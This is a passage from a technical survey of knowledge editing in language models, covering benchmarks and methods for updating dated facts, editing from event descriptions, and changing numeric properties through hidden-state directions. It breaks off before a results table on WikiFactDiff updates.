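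The standard notation, $(s,r,o\rightarrow o^*)$, is the same for correcting an error and for updating a fact that has changed. It gives the old and new objects, but not whether the old one was ever true or when it stopped being true. That was enough for CounterFact, whose edits are invented falsehoods without dates. Wikidata's date qualifiers distinguish the two cases. A contributor can overwrite an entry that names the wrong mayor, but can record a change of mayor by adding a second entry and giving the first an end date.

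An edit that changes the answer for every date therefore fully corrects an answer that was always wrong, but it fails as an update when the fact itself has changed. Tests of efficacy, generalization and specificity don't distinguish these two cases unless some of the questions are about the past.

Yin and colleagues add a start time and an end time to each fact:

$$(s,r,o,t_s,t_u)\rightarrow(s,r,o^*,t_s^*,t_u^*)$$

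The old fact held from $t_s$ to $t_u$, and the new one holds from $t_s^*$ to $t_u^*$, where $t_u^*$ is left empty while the new fact is still true. The old and new facts can also have the same object, in which case the edit only extends the period, as when a president stays in office for another year.

### What editing did to the past

Their benchmark, AToKe, has 8,820 sequences of dated facts from YAGO, a knowledge base drawn largely from Wikipedia. One sequence lists Obama, Trump and Biden with their years as president. Each edit starts from the latest fact in the sequence that GPT-J could recall. One part of the benchmark tests a single update, another tests several updates in a row, and a third tests extending the period for which a fact holds. Yin and colleagues also added an invented future fact to every sequence, so that newer models could be tested on a fact absent from their training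 data.

Some questions give the years, and others use words like "current" and "previous". These are the results for single updates to GPT-J, in percent, with and without the remedy that Yin and colleagues propose, METO:

| Editor | Current fact, with years | Current fact, no years | Past fact, with years | Past fact, no years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.5 | 32.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| MEND with METO | 83.3 | 25.4 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
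| ROME | 100.0 | 81.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| ROME with METO | 100.0 | 78.9 | 20.3 | 16.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 75.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.4 | 74.1 | 30.3 | 24.3 |

Without METO, the edited models almost never answered questions about the past correctly, even though the edit prompts included the years. After a series of updates, they got at most 0.3% of the dated historical questions right.

METO works with any of these editors. It first finds the fact the model currently holds, then edits in both that fact and the new one, each with its years. It also trains the model to produce the years, such as "2017 to 2021" after "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from". After a series of updates, METO raised the historical score to between 16% and 22%, but in the single-update test it lowered MEMIT's score on the current fact by 13 points.

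ROME scores 99.9% on the part of AToKe that extends the period for which a fact holds. The correct name is the same before and after the edit, so this score doesn't show that the model learned the new end date.

The near-zero historical scores probably exaggerate how much the edits erased. Yin and colleagues don't report how the unedited GPT-J does on the same questions. In *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter filter, keeping a case only if GPT-J answered every version of the question about the old fact correctly and every version about the new fact wrongly. Only 144 of 8,819 single updates passed. Historical accuracy was 29.9% on these cases, compared with 20.3% on the full set. Zhao and colleagues label both figures as results of their own editor, SPIKE, but the full-set scores are identical to those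 of ROME with METO. Whichever editor was used, most of the historical answers on the filtered cases were wrong, even though GPT-J had answered those questions correctly before the edits. Zhao and colleagues also found that 83% of AToKe concerns which team an athlete plays for, so its scores are weak evidence about other relations.

### Finding and dating a change

Later benchmarks use different methods to find real changes. *AKEW* (2024) uses Wikidata's start and end times to find subjects whose current object differs from the previous one. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) compares snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024. Many of the differences concern facts older than the Wikidata edits, so a new entry may be a late addition or a correction rather than a recent change. Comparing snapshots alone can't distinguish these cases. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024)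 also uses start and end times, but stores the edits in a graph outside the model, where a new fact doesn't overwrite an old one.

The year alone is often too coarse to show when a fact holds. In 2025, for example, the United States had two presidents, Biden until January 20 and Trump afterwards. Zhao and colleagues therefore built MTKE, a benchmark of 17,060 sequences with dates given to the year, month or day. Errors are still possible when dates are given to the day. The paper defines a period as including its first day but not its last, which makes Trump the president on January 20, 2025, but the answer in its worked example is Biden.

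A fact can also become true again. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) record dated changes in facts from January 2024 to October 2025. Their entries for the world's richest person are, in order, Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos, Arnault, Musk, Larry Ellison (for a single day in September 2025) and Musk again. After an edit from Ellison to Musk, Musk is both the current answer and a past one, so a test can't separate current from historical answers by name alone. One of their questions asks for everyone who held the position during 2024, which requires the model to combine several dated facts.

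### Where the date enters

An unedited model can often answer questions about facts tied to a date. To find out how, *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied causal tracing to 500 such facts that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 recalled correctly, adding noise to the subject in some runs and to the date in others.

When the subject was damaged, restoring the MLPs in layers 4 to 8 at the last subject token had the strongest effects. Restoring the layer 4 MLP recovered 55 percentage points of probability on average. Restoring the same MLPs did almost nothing when the date was damaged instead. The hidden state at the last subject token was nearly the same for an old and a new date, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97.

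The date took another route. Attention carried it to the end of the prompt starting at about layer 5, with an effect of 36 points at layer 10. Information about the subject arrived there later, around layer 16. The similarity between the two dates' hidden states at the end of the prompt first rose to about 0.82, then fell to about 0.70 in the upper layers.

Huang and colleagues explain these results by proposing that early MLPs retrieve information about the subject regardless of the date, and that later layers use the date to select an answer. In the Toronto example, the early MLPs would make both Tory and Chow available, and the later layers would select one. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) also links time-specific recall to attention, in particular a set of "temporal heads".

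Huang and colleagues further tested the role of attention in an edited model by blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the date. Blocking it in layers 2 to 8 cut the share of records with both dated answers right from 74% to 23%, while undated answers stayed at 76% correct. Blocking it in layers 9 to 15 made no difference, although tracing had found the strongest date effects there. The results support the role of attention, which seems to have carried over the necessary date information by layer 8. They also show that a layer with a large traced effect isn't always necessary.

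The tracing results help to explain why ROME and MEMIT lose the past. If $k_{\text{old}}$ and $k_{\text{new}}$ are the keys at the last subject token under the two dates, a weight change $\Delta W$ satisfies

$$\|\Delta W k_{\text{new}}-\Delta W k_{\text{old}}\|\le\|\Delta W\|\,\|k_{\text{new}}-k_{\text{old}}\|$$

When the keys are close together, a weight change shifts the output by almost the same amount for both dates. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.97 still differ by $\sqrt{2-2\times0.97}\approx0.24$, about a quarter of their length. A large enough weight change could therefore return a different value for each date, though probably with more damage to other facts. Huang and colleagues go too far in concluding that no edit at this point can do so.

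### One value for both dates

PRISM Edit doesn't try to separate the dates at the subject. It searches for one value that the later layers can read as Tory or Chow, depending on the date in the prompt. If $\delta$ is the change to the hidden state at the last subject token, PRISM Edit solves

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda_{\text{old}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}+\lambda_{\text{bare}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{bare}}+\Omega(\delta)$$

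Each $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of the right answer to one kind of prompt. In the Toronto case, the right answer is Chow in the first term, where the prompt is about 2024, Tory in the second, where it is about 2020, and Chow in the third, where it has no date. $\Omega$ limits the size of the change and its side effects. Huang and colleagues set both weights to 2. PRISM Edit then writes the result into several MLP layers with an update like AlphaEdit's.

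To check whether one value can work for all three prompts, they put it directly into the hidden state without changing any weights. The model answered all three correctly for 98 of 100 records. With a value optimized only for the new answer, it did so for one record.

They tested the full editor on a new benchmark, TimeConflict, which has 22,708 records for 24 Wikidata relations. Each record pairs an object that starts in 2023 or later with the one before it and gives dates to the day, though the main experiments use only the year. A second version replaces the new object with a random one from the same relation, so that Thomas Müller succeeds Tory in Toronto. These are the results for 1,000 real changes on Llama 3, in percent:

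| Editor | Date after the change | Date before the change | Both dates right | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 4.0 | 14.9 |
| METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 19.4 | 34.1 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 37.4 | 61.7 |

PRISM Edit got both dates right for 22.8% of the invented changes and 82.4% of a set of CounterFact records with added dates, beating every other editor in the table in both cases. ROME scored at or near zero on every measure, including the current answer, so its result reflects a general breakdown over many edits rather than a problem with dates.

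The unedited model knew only 15.7% of the old answers, so PRISM Edit's 60.8% must come largely from old answers that it wrote into the model rather than ones it preserved. To update Toronto's mayor this way, a user has to supply both Tory's and Chow's names, with a date for each.

On GPT-J, AlphaEdit did almost as well as PRISM Edit when it made two separate edits, one for each date. It got both dates right for 95.3% of the real changes, compared with PRISM Edit's 97.7%. This may be because the two edits share a key, so the layer returns a mixture of their values, and later layers can still select a value from the mixture based on the date. PRISM Edit's clear advantage was on undated prompts, where it scored 91.2% against AlphaEdit's 48.0%.

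GRACE, which stores edits outside the weights, got both dates right for 93.5% of the real changes on Llama 3. But when the wording changed, it did no better than the unedited model.

TimeConflict also includes relations in which the old object stays correct after a new one is added. It has 1,519 records for "award received", and a scientist who wins a second award has still received the first. When a question about her awards gives no date, the expected answer is the newer award, although both are correct.

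### Questions without a date

"Who is the mayor of Toronto?" means the mayor at the time of the question, and the model has to infer that time. Its training text covers many years and may contain more about Tory than about Chow. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a model can produce the newer answer but prefers the older one when the question has no date. They tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office. The models preferred the older answer for 4% to 10% of the changes whose newer answer they could produce. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases.

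The preference can be much stronger in larger and more recent models. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province certain old addresses belonged to. At least 20 models had learned of the reform, since they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned it. But 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions. When the question began with "as of" and a post-reform month, six of the 20 were right every time.

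Where the date appeared also mattered. Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68% of their answers. With reasoning turned on and "as of" in the question, seven of eight models never did this. Giving models a tool to look up the date hardly helped, because five of the six tested without reasoning never used it. These comparisons rest on single runs of 80 questions.

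Part of the effect comes from the questions, since an address with an abolished district can lead a model to answer with the old province. When Phan and Nguyen used the new names of wards instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

If a model already knows the new province, an edit has to change its default answer rather than insert the province again. PRISM Edit's third term targets this default directly. In a test on 100 TimeConflict records, accuracy on undated questions was between 36% and 45% without the term and between 69% and 78% with it. But the term also ties the undated answer to whoever held the office at the time of the edit. Once Toronto has another mayor, the model will again answer the undated question incorrectly,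 though its answers about 2020 and 2024 will still be right.

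## New events that change many facts (from early 2024)

The edits described so far start from a known change in one fact, such as the name of a city's mayor. Such a change usually comes from an event that also affects other people and organizations. A news report may give only the result of an election or the terms of a merger, so readers have to work out which other facts changed.

| Effect | A member of parliament defeats a sitting mayor | A company buys a competitor |
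|---|---|---|
| Adds | The winner is mayor | The buyer owns the competitor and its brands |
| Ends | The loser's term, and the winner's seat if the law forbids holding both posts | The competitor's independence and its stock listing |
| Leaves open | Who will take the empty seat | Who will run the acquired business |
| Makes more likely | The policies the winner campaigned on | Job cuts where the two companies overlap |
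| Leaves unchanged | Both candidates' birthplaces | Who founded the competitor |

An ordinary triple edit suits only the case in the first row. When a seat is empty, for instance, there is no new object to insert. The tests in RippleEdits cover some consequences of an edit, but each starts from a change to one subject and relation. An election changes facts about at least three subjects: the winner, the loser and the city.

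### Editing from a description of an event

*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the ELKEN benchmark to test such cases. In the paper's example, Lionel Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan. The edited model should give Inter Milan as his club and Serie A as his league. It should answer "unknown" when asked for Inter Miami's captain, because Messi held that role and the event description doesn't include a successor. It should also predict higher ticket revenue for Inter Milan.

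ELKEN has 1,515 invented events. Peng and colleagues made 841 of them by writing templates for 16 types of event, such as a player's transfer, and filling them with well-known names from Wikidata. Three annotators went through 81 relations and listed the triples that each type of event would change. This produced 6,449 factual questions, 3,307 about facts that should change and 3,142 about facts that should not. Another 10,150 questions are about future tendencies. GPT-3.5 generated these questions and the other 674 events, and annotators checked the test portion.

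The factual answers are triples, so the format can record many of an event's consequences once someone has listed them. ELKEN tests whether an editor can infer those consequences from the event alone.

Peng and colleagues compared five methods. Fine-tuning trains the model on the event descriptions. Two retrieval methods look up a stored event and put it in the prompt, one by matching words and the other by comparing meaning. SERAC uses its classifier to decide whether a stored event applies. In-context editing always puts the correct event in the prompt. They left out ROME and MEMIT, which need triples. The table gives results, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and for the best method on GPT-4. "Whole event" is the share of events for which the model answered every question about changed facts correctly.

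| Method | Changed facts | Whole event | Unaffected facts kept | Tendencies, multiple choice | Tendencies, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 4.1 | 0.2 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 59.7 |
| Retrieval by words | 57.5 | 24.1 | 39.6 | 72.5 | 43.9 |
| Retrieval by meaning | 60.4 | 25.6 | 39.1 | 79.2 | 53.6 |
| SERAC | 27.4 | 7.4 | 71.1 | 76.4 | 54.7 |
| Event in the prompt | 64.5 | 26.6 | 39.8 | 88.0 | 59.6 |
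| Event in the prompt, GPT-4 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 56.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 |

Even with the right event in its prompt, GPT-4 got all the changed facts right for only 39% of events. Adding the event also changed many answers that should have stayed the same, though the test requires an exact match, so it counts harmless rewording as a change.

The tendency scores are less informative about editing. Fine-tuning taught Mistral almost none of the changed facts, yet its open answers about tendencies scored as well as those from a model with the event in its prompt. On multiple-choice questions about unrelated tendencies, it gave the same answers as before fine-tuning. A model may therefore be able to guess many of the expected answers from the question. GPT-4 graded the open answers, and on a sample of 120, it scored them slightly higher than a human did.

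The correct answer is "unknown" for 797 of the 2,171 test questions about changed facts. With the event in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 63.6% of these correctly, compared with 79.9% of those with a named answer. Only GPT-3.5 did better on the "unknown" questions, but this may be because it tends to answer "unknown" too often. GPT-3.5 correctly answered only 23.3% of the questions that needed background knowledge, such as which league Inter Milan plays in, although it could recall 82.2% of that knowledge when asked directly.

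### What to hold fixed

An isolated triple can also leave the consequences of an edit undefined. Suppose an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. The model already stores the facts that the tower is in France and that Tokyo is in Japan. One of these has to change, but the triple doesn't determine which. To describe this problem, *EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *deduction anchor* for the existing facts that stay true throughout the edit, and *editing boundary* for everything that follows from the anchor together with the edit.

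Let $K$ be what the model knows, $E$ the edit, $A$ the anchor, and $\mathcal{B}(X)$ everything that follows logically from a set $X$. The boundary is $\mathcal{B}(A\cup E)$. An edit removes the facts that contradict the boundary, then adds $E$ and all that follows:

$$D=\{p\in K:\neg p\in\mathcal{B}(A\cup E)\},\qquad K'=\mathcal{B}\big((K\setminus D)\cup E\big)$$

The result depends on the choice of anchor.

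| Anchor | Result of moving the tower to Tokyo |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither old fact contradicts the edit on its own, so both stay, and the tower is in both France and Japan |
| Every fact that doesn't contradict the edit on its own | The anchor contains both old facts and produces the same contradiction |
| Tokyo is in Japan | The tower is in Japan |
| The tower is in France | Tokyo is in France |

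In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the first two anchors make the edited knowledge useless. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier research implicitly relied on one or the other. The last two anchors are consistent but give opposite answers about where Tokyo is. An event description can decide between them. If the event is that a Japanese company buys the tower, takes it apart and rebuilds it in Tokyo, then Tokyo is still in Japan.

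RippleEdits made a choice of this kind when one of its rules gave Prince his new sibling's mother, although giving the sibling Prince's mother would have been just as consistent. The problem is most serious for invented edits. When an update is real, there is a fact about what else has changed, even if the triple doesn't determine it.

Liu and colleagues predicted that contradictions would make a language model less certain, since it does not follow classical logic. They added sentences such as "A is located near to B" to the prompt, where A and B were cities in different countries, and asked which country A is in. The probability of the top answer fell, and it seemed to fall further in models with stronger reasoning. However, they compared this only with a prompt that had no added sentence, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a contradiction from the effect of adding any sentence.

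They then tested whether event descriptions help. Starting from CounterFact, they had GPT-3.5 discard edits that could not happen in the future, then write an event and five questions for each remaining edit. The description did not answer at least one of the five questions, for which the correct reply was "I don't know". An unedited Llama-2 generally gave more certain answers with the event in its prompt than with the bare fact. This result doesn't show that the answers were more accurate, and a description will raise certainty simply by containing more of the answers.

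### Splitting an event into triples

An editor can split an event into triples and insert them one by one. Liu and colleagues tried this, using GPT-3.5 to do the splitting, and compared it with putting the full description in the prompt and with their own method, Self-Edit. In Self-Edit, the model writes questions about the event and answers them with the description in its prompt. Fine-tuning then trains the model to recite the event before answering.

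These results cover questions that the description can answer, with one event at a time. An automatic scorer rated each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it agreed with the event and how natural it sounded.

| Editor | Form of the event | Agreement | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 0.347 | 0.833 |
| ROME | Triples | 0.344 | 0.655 |
| MEMIT | Triples | 0.342 | 0.630 |
| PMET | Triples | 0.350 | 0.814 |
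| GRACE | Triples | 0.441 | 0.690 |
| Self-Edit | Full description | 0.523 | 0.816 |
| In-context editing | Full description | 0.739 | 0.898 |

ROME, MEMIT and PMET barely changed agreement. In-context editing led by a wide margin, but with 59 descriptions in the prompt its score dropped to 0.495, below Self-Edit's 0.523. Self-Edit was still poor at recognizing questions without an answer, with an F1 score of 0.31.

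These comparisons change both the editor and the form of the input at once. *AKEW* separates their effects better by giving the same update in three forms: a clean triple, a paragraph that contains the fact, and all the triples that ChatGPT extracts from the paragraph. ChatGPT wrote the paragraphs for the CounterFact edits, and Wikipedia supplied those for WikiUpdate, a set of real changes. Each update is a single fact, so the benchmark measures how much the form of the input hurts editing without the added difficulty of an event's consequences. The table shows how often GPT-J gave the new answer, in percent. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights.

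| Editor | CounterFact: triple | Paragraph | Extracted triples | WikiUpdate: triple | Paragraph | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.7 | 2.7 | 21.0 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 91.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| ROME | 99.6 | Not possible | 16.7 | 99.6 | Not possible | 2.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | Not possible | 16.3 | 99.8 | Not possible | 2.3 |
| IKE | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |

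ROME and MEMIT can use a paragraph only after triples are extracted from it, and they then score more than 80 points lower than with a clean triple. The IKE results are the clearest evidence about the effect of format, because the same editor does much better with the paragraph than with its extracted triples. *AKEW* attributes IKE's lower score with extracted triples to retrieval. When asked who leads the United Kingdom, IKE may retrieve the triple with Rishi Sunak's date of birth instead of the one with his office.

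Poor extraction explains only some of the failures. In a sample of 100 failed MEMIT edits from CounterFact, missing or ambiguous triples caused 22% of the failures and the editing itself caused 78%. In most of the editing failures, the model gave an irrelevant answer rather than the old one. This would be consistent with edits interfering with each other, since a paragraph about the iPhone 5 yields several triples with the same subject, and ROME and MEMIT use the same key for all of them.

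In WikiUpdate's Sunak example, ChatGPT extracted "Rishi Sunak has served as Prime Minister of the United Kingdom", with Sunak as the subject, but the test question is about the United Kingdom. ROME's edits work in only one direction, from subject to object, so even a successful edit to this triple would probably not change the answer.

### Extracted triples on ELKEN

He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, ran the editors that Peng and colleagues had left out. GPT-4o split each ELKEN event into triples for the editors that change parameters, while the other methods received the original text. He, Song and colleagues dropped the tendency questions because future trends depend on more than one event.

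The examples in their extraction prompt show that splitting an event into triples can lose information. In one event, Paul Wight founded NexGen Technologies in Bergen and appointed Martin Allen as its chief executive. The example answer has a triple for the founder and another for the chief executive, but none for Bergen. Another event, Serena Williams's retirement, becomes the prompt "Serena Williams retires from" with "professional tennis" as the new object. ROME would then train the model to produce the name of the sport she has left, but nothing in the edit indicates that she no longer plays it. The extraction prompt also limits the triples to facts in the event, so those for Messi's transfer need not include his new league or the vacant captaincy.

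These results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in percent correct. SCR, He and colleagues' baseline, stores the event texts, retrieves the closest ones and asks the model which is relevant before it answers.

| Editor | One event: changed facts | One event: unaffected facts | Events in sequence: changed facts | Events in sequence: unaffected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.1 | 56.7 | 7.1 | 56.7 |
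| ROME | 17.4 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.6 | 40.6 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| In-context editing | 46.2 | 66.3 | 46.2 | 66.3 |
| SCR | 43.6 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 50.9 |

After a single event, ROME gained about 10 points on changed facts and lost 33 on unaffected ones. In-context editing improved scores on both, but it was always given the right event, which is unrealistic. SCR has to find the event itself and still did far better than ROME or AlphaEdit.

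The scores don't show whether ROME fails mainly because of missing triples or because of the editing itself. Giving ROME the full list of changed triples that ELKEN's annotators wrote would help separate the two causes. That test would favor splitting events into triples, because the annotators would already have worked out the consequences. It would still exclude the "unknown" answers, unless the editor treated "unknown" as an ordinary object.

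Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, report the same pattern on ELKEN. The two studies share most of their authors and use the same GPT-4o extraction, so the second is not an independent replication. It adds a possible reason why repeated weight changes are harmful, which matters here because splitting an event means making several edits.

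A model's hidden states vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. If $s_k$ is the usual size of the states in direction $k$ and an edit shifts them by $c_k$, the relative change is

$$R_k=\frac{|c_k|}{s_k}$$

A shift of 0.05 is negligible where the usual size is 10, but it is five times the usual size where that is 0.01. If $T$ edits all shift values in the same direction, the relative change is about $T$ times that of one edit, so splitting an event into five triples would cause about five times the distortion. Ren and colleagues present this as an idealized worst case, since real edits can partly cancel out.

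They also found that larger relative changes were associated with worse performance for ROME, with rank correlations between -0.86 and -0.91 on all four measures. AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation on any of them. ROME's correlations don't establish that distortion causes errors or the reverse, because both increase as edits accumulate.

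## Numbers and quantities (from early 2024)

A merger changes a company's owner, headcount and revenue. Triples can record such numbers, as in (Japan, population, 125.44 million), and these facts are common. *AFCS* (2026), a method for building training text from Wikipedia, extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million articles, and 19.6% of the facts came from numeric attributes. It counts facts from prose and tables separately, so the total share containing a number is probably higher.

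### Nearly right answers

If the right answer is Paris, then Rome and Berlin are both simply wrong. Numbers are different. The philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902, and 1903 is a much better answer than 1802. Most editing tests score both as zero. The efficacy formula in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) is typical:

$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(o_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_t P(t\mid s_i,r_i)\big)\Big]$$

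The bracket is 1 if the model's top answer is exactly the new object and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over all edits. ROME's training objective also doesn't measure how far a wrong number is from the target. It depends only on the probability of the exact target, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to 1903 or to 1802. Models often split a number into several tokens, and the objective weights these tokens equally, even though an error in the first digit is usually far more serious than one in the last.

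Scoring by distance would fix this, but the right measure of distance depends on the property. An error of 1,000 people is large for a village and trivial for Japan, so population errors should be measured as percentages. Percentages make little sense for years, because 1802 is only about 5% away from 1902. Longitudes of 179 and -179 degrees look far apart but are only two degrees apart.

An edit also has a size of its own. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024), in *WikiFactDiff*, give the example of Japan, whose recorded population went from 125.96 to 125.44 million. That is a change of 0.4%, so a test that allowed errors of 1% would pass a model that no one had edited. One alternative is to measure how far the answer $\hat y$ has moved from the old figure toward the new one:

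$$\frac{\hat y-y_{\text{old}}}{y_{\text{new}}-y_{\text{old}}}$$

This is 0 for the old figure, 1 for the new one and 0.5 for 125.70 million. Precision still needs separate treatment, because "125 million" is a correct rounding of the new figure (the old one rounds to 126 million) but would fail an exact match with "125.44 million".

Numerical distance alone can't catch every error. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorts errors from published news corrections into categories that include wrong values, wrong dates, and wrong units or periods. One article reported a strike at 29 plants instead of 31, and another dated the first iPhone to 2004 instead of 2007. A third gave the correct figure for a price change, 3.5%, but was still false because it reported a rise instead of a fall.

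### Directions for numeric properties

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) investigated whether models represent numeric properties in order, like points on a line. For each of six Wikidata properties, they sampled 1,000 well-known entities and asked the model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They saved the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name, about 30% of the way through the layers, and recorded the model's numeric answer, whether or not it was correct.

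In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a hidden state $x$ is a list of 5,120 numbers. Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares regression to find a few directions $w_1,\ldots,w_k$ in this space that predict the model's answer. Apart from a constant, the prediction is

$$\hat y=c_1(w_1\cdot x)+\cdots+c_k(w_k\cdot x)$$

Partial least squares picks directions in which hidden states vary together with the answer, while the more familiar principal component analysis picks those in which they vary most. The table shows the best fit for each property, measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

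| Property | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Two to six directions were enough to reach 95% of the best fit. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers, the regression produced no useful fit, so the original result doesn't come merely from having thousands of dimensions to choose from.

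A good fit shows that the hidden state contains the information but not that the model uses it. To test this, they took 100 new entities per property and pushed their hidden states along one direction $u$ at a time:

$$h'=h+\alpha u$$

They did this in five neighboring layers, at up to four tokens around the name, and tried 80 values of $\alpha$. These are some of Llama 2 13B's answers, with $\alpha$ scaled to run from -1 to 1. The directions are numbered in the order the regression found them.

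| $\alpha$ | Popper's birth year, direction 1 | Popper's birth year, direction 5 | Population of Zittau, direction 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0 (no change) | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| -0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| -1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |

Heinzerling and Inui measured the effect with a rank correlation between $\alpha$ and the answer. The correlation is close to 1 if larger pushes reliably produce larger numbers. For Popper it was 0.91 along direction 1 and 0.98 along direction 5. Direction 1 is less regular than it appears in the table, since pushes between -0.4 and -0.7 gave a birth year of 1619.

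The rank correlation for Zittau, a German town, was also 0.98, although a small push made the model put its population at 10 million and a larger one made it give the population of the whole Earth. A rank correlation measures only the order of the answers, not their size. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model jumps to figures it has often seen in training, such as 1.3 billion for China.

Averaged over the 100 entities, the correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation had by far the worst regression fit but one of the strongest responses to a push, so how easily a property can be read from a hidden state is a poor guide to how well it can be changed there. The other three models led to similar conclusions. All these tests used well-known entities, common properties and English questions, on which models are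 likely to do best.

### A dial, not a choice of objects

ROME starts from the new object and searches for a vector that makes the model produce it. Heinzerling and Inui start from a direction and observe which number the model produces. Moving along that direction gives later years one way and earlier years the other, with no target object involved. This method suits quantities because they have an order, which cities such as "Seattle" and "Paris" lack.

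But it is hard to get a specific value this way. To correct a birth year to 1940, an editor would have to try different pushes until one produced 1940, and it's possible that none would. Along direction 5, the model's output for Popper's birth year goes from 1929 with a push of 0.3 to 1957 with a push of 0.4. The same push can also have very different effects on different entities.

The change is also temporary, because Heinzerling and Inui alter the model's activations while it answers a question and leave its weights unchanged. Without this intervention, the model answers 1902 again. MEMIT's method might make the edit last, because it first finds a change to a hidden state and then adjusts the weights to produce it. A numeric version could restrict that change to $\alpha u$, but Heinzerling and Inui did not try this.

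### Other numbers that move

Pushing along a birth-year direction also changed the death years that Llama 2 13B gave, with a correlation of 0.68. Across all pairs of properties, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53, so a push had nearly as regular an effect on the wrong property as on the right one. (The 13B average of 0.85, with a reported spread of only 0.07, is hard to reconcile with the separate figures for longitude and population.)

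Some of these side effects may be reasonable. People can't die before they are born and rarely live past 100, so a large change to a birth year can require a new death year. For example, a model edited to give 2012 as someone's birth year should not give 1994 as his death year. But if a biographer finds that Popper was born a year earlier than recorded, his death year should stay the same. The correlations don't show how many years the death date moved, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

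Heinzerling and Inui suggest that models use some of the same directions for "small" and "large" across many properties, and that the larger model also has more specific ones. Later work supports this. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the representation of one attribute often predicts the size of related ones, and that some attributes influence others more than those others influence them. Irrelevant numbers in the prompt also disturbed the answers, especially in smaller models. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that related attributes overlap in the middle layers and separate later. ROME and MEMIT edit early and middle layers, so a numeric edit might spread to other quantities, but this remains a prediction.

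### Weight edits to numbers

Few datasets directly test edits to numbers. CounterFact has no numeric objects, and *AKEW* took its real-world updates only from relations whose objects are entities. The main exception is WikiFactDiff, for which Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared Wikidata from January 2021 with Wikidata from February 2023 and kept changes in populations, employee counts and similar figures. Population updates were so common that they kept only one in 14 for their experiments. They left out coordinates because small rounding differences made unchanged locations look changed. They also removed facts that depend on certain qualifiers, such as a film's review score of 83%, which means little without the reviewer's name.

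These results are for 10,412 updates to GPT-J, each made separately. "New wins" is the percentage of cases in which the new object was more probable than the old one, and "gap" is the average difference between their probabilities in percentage points.

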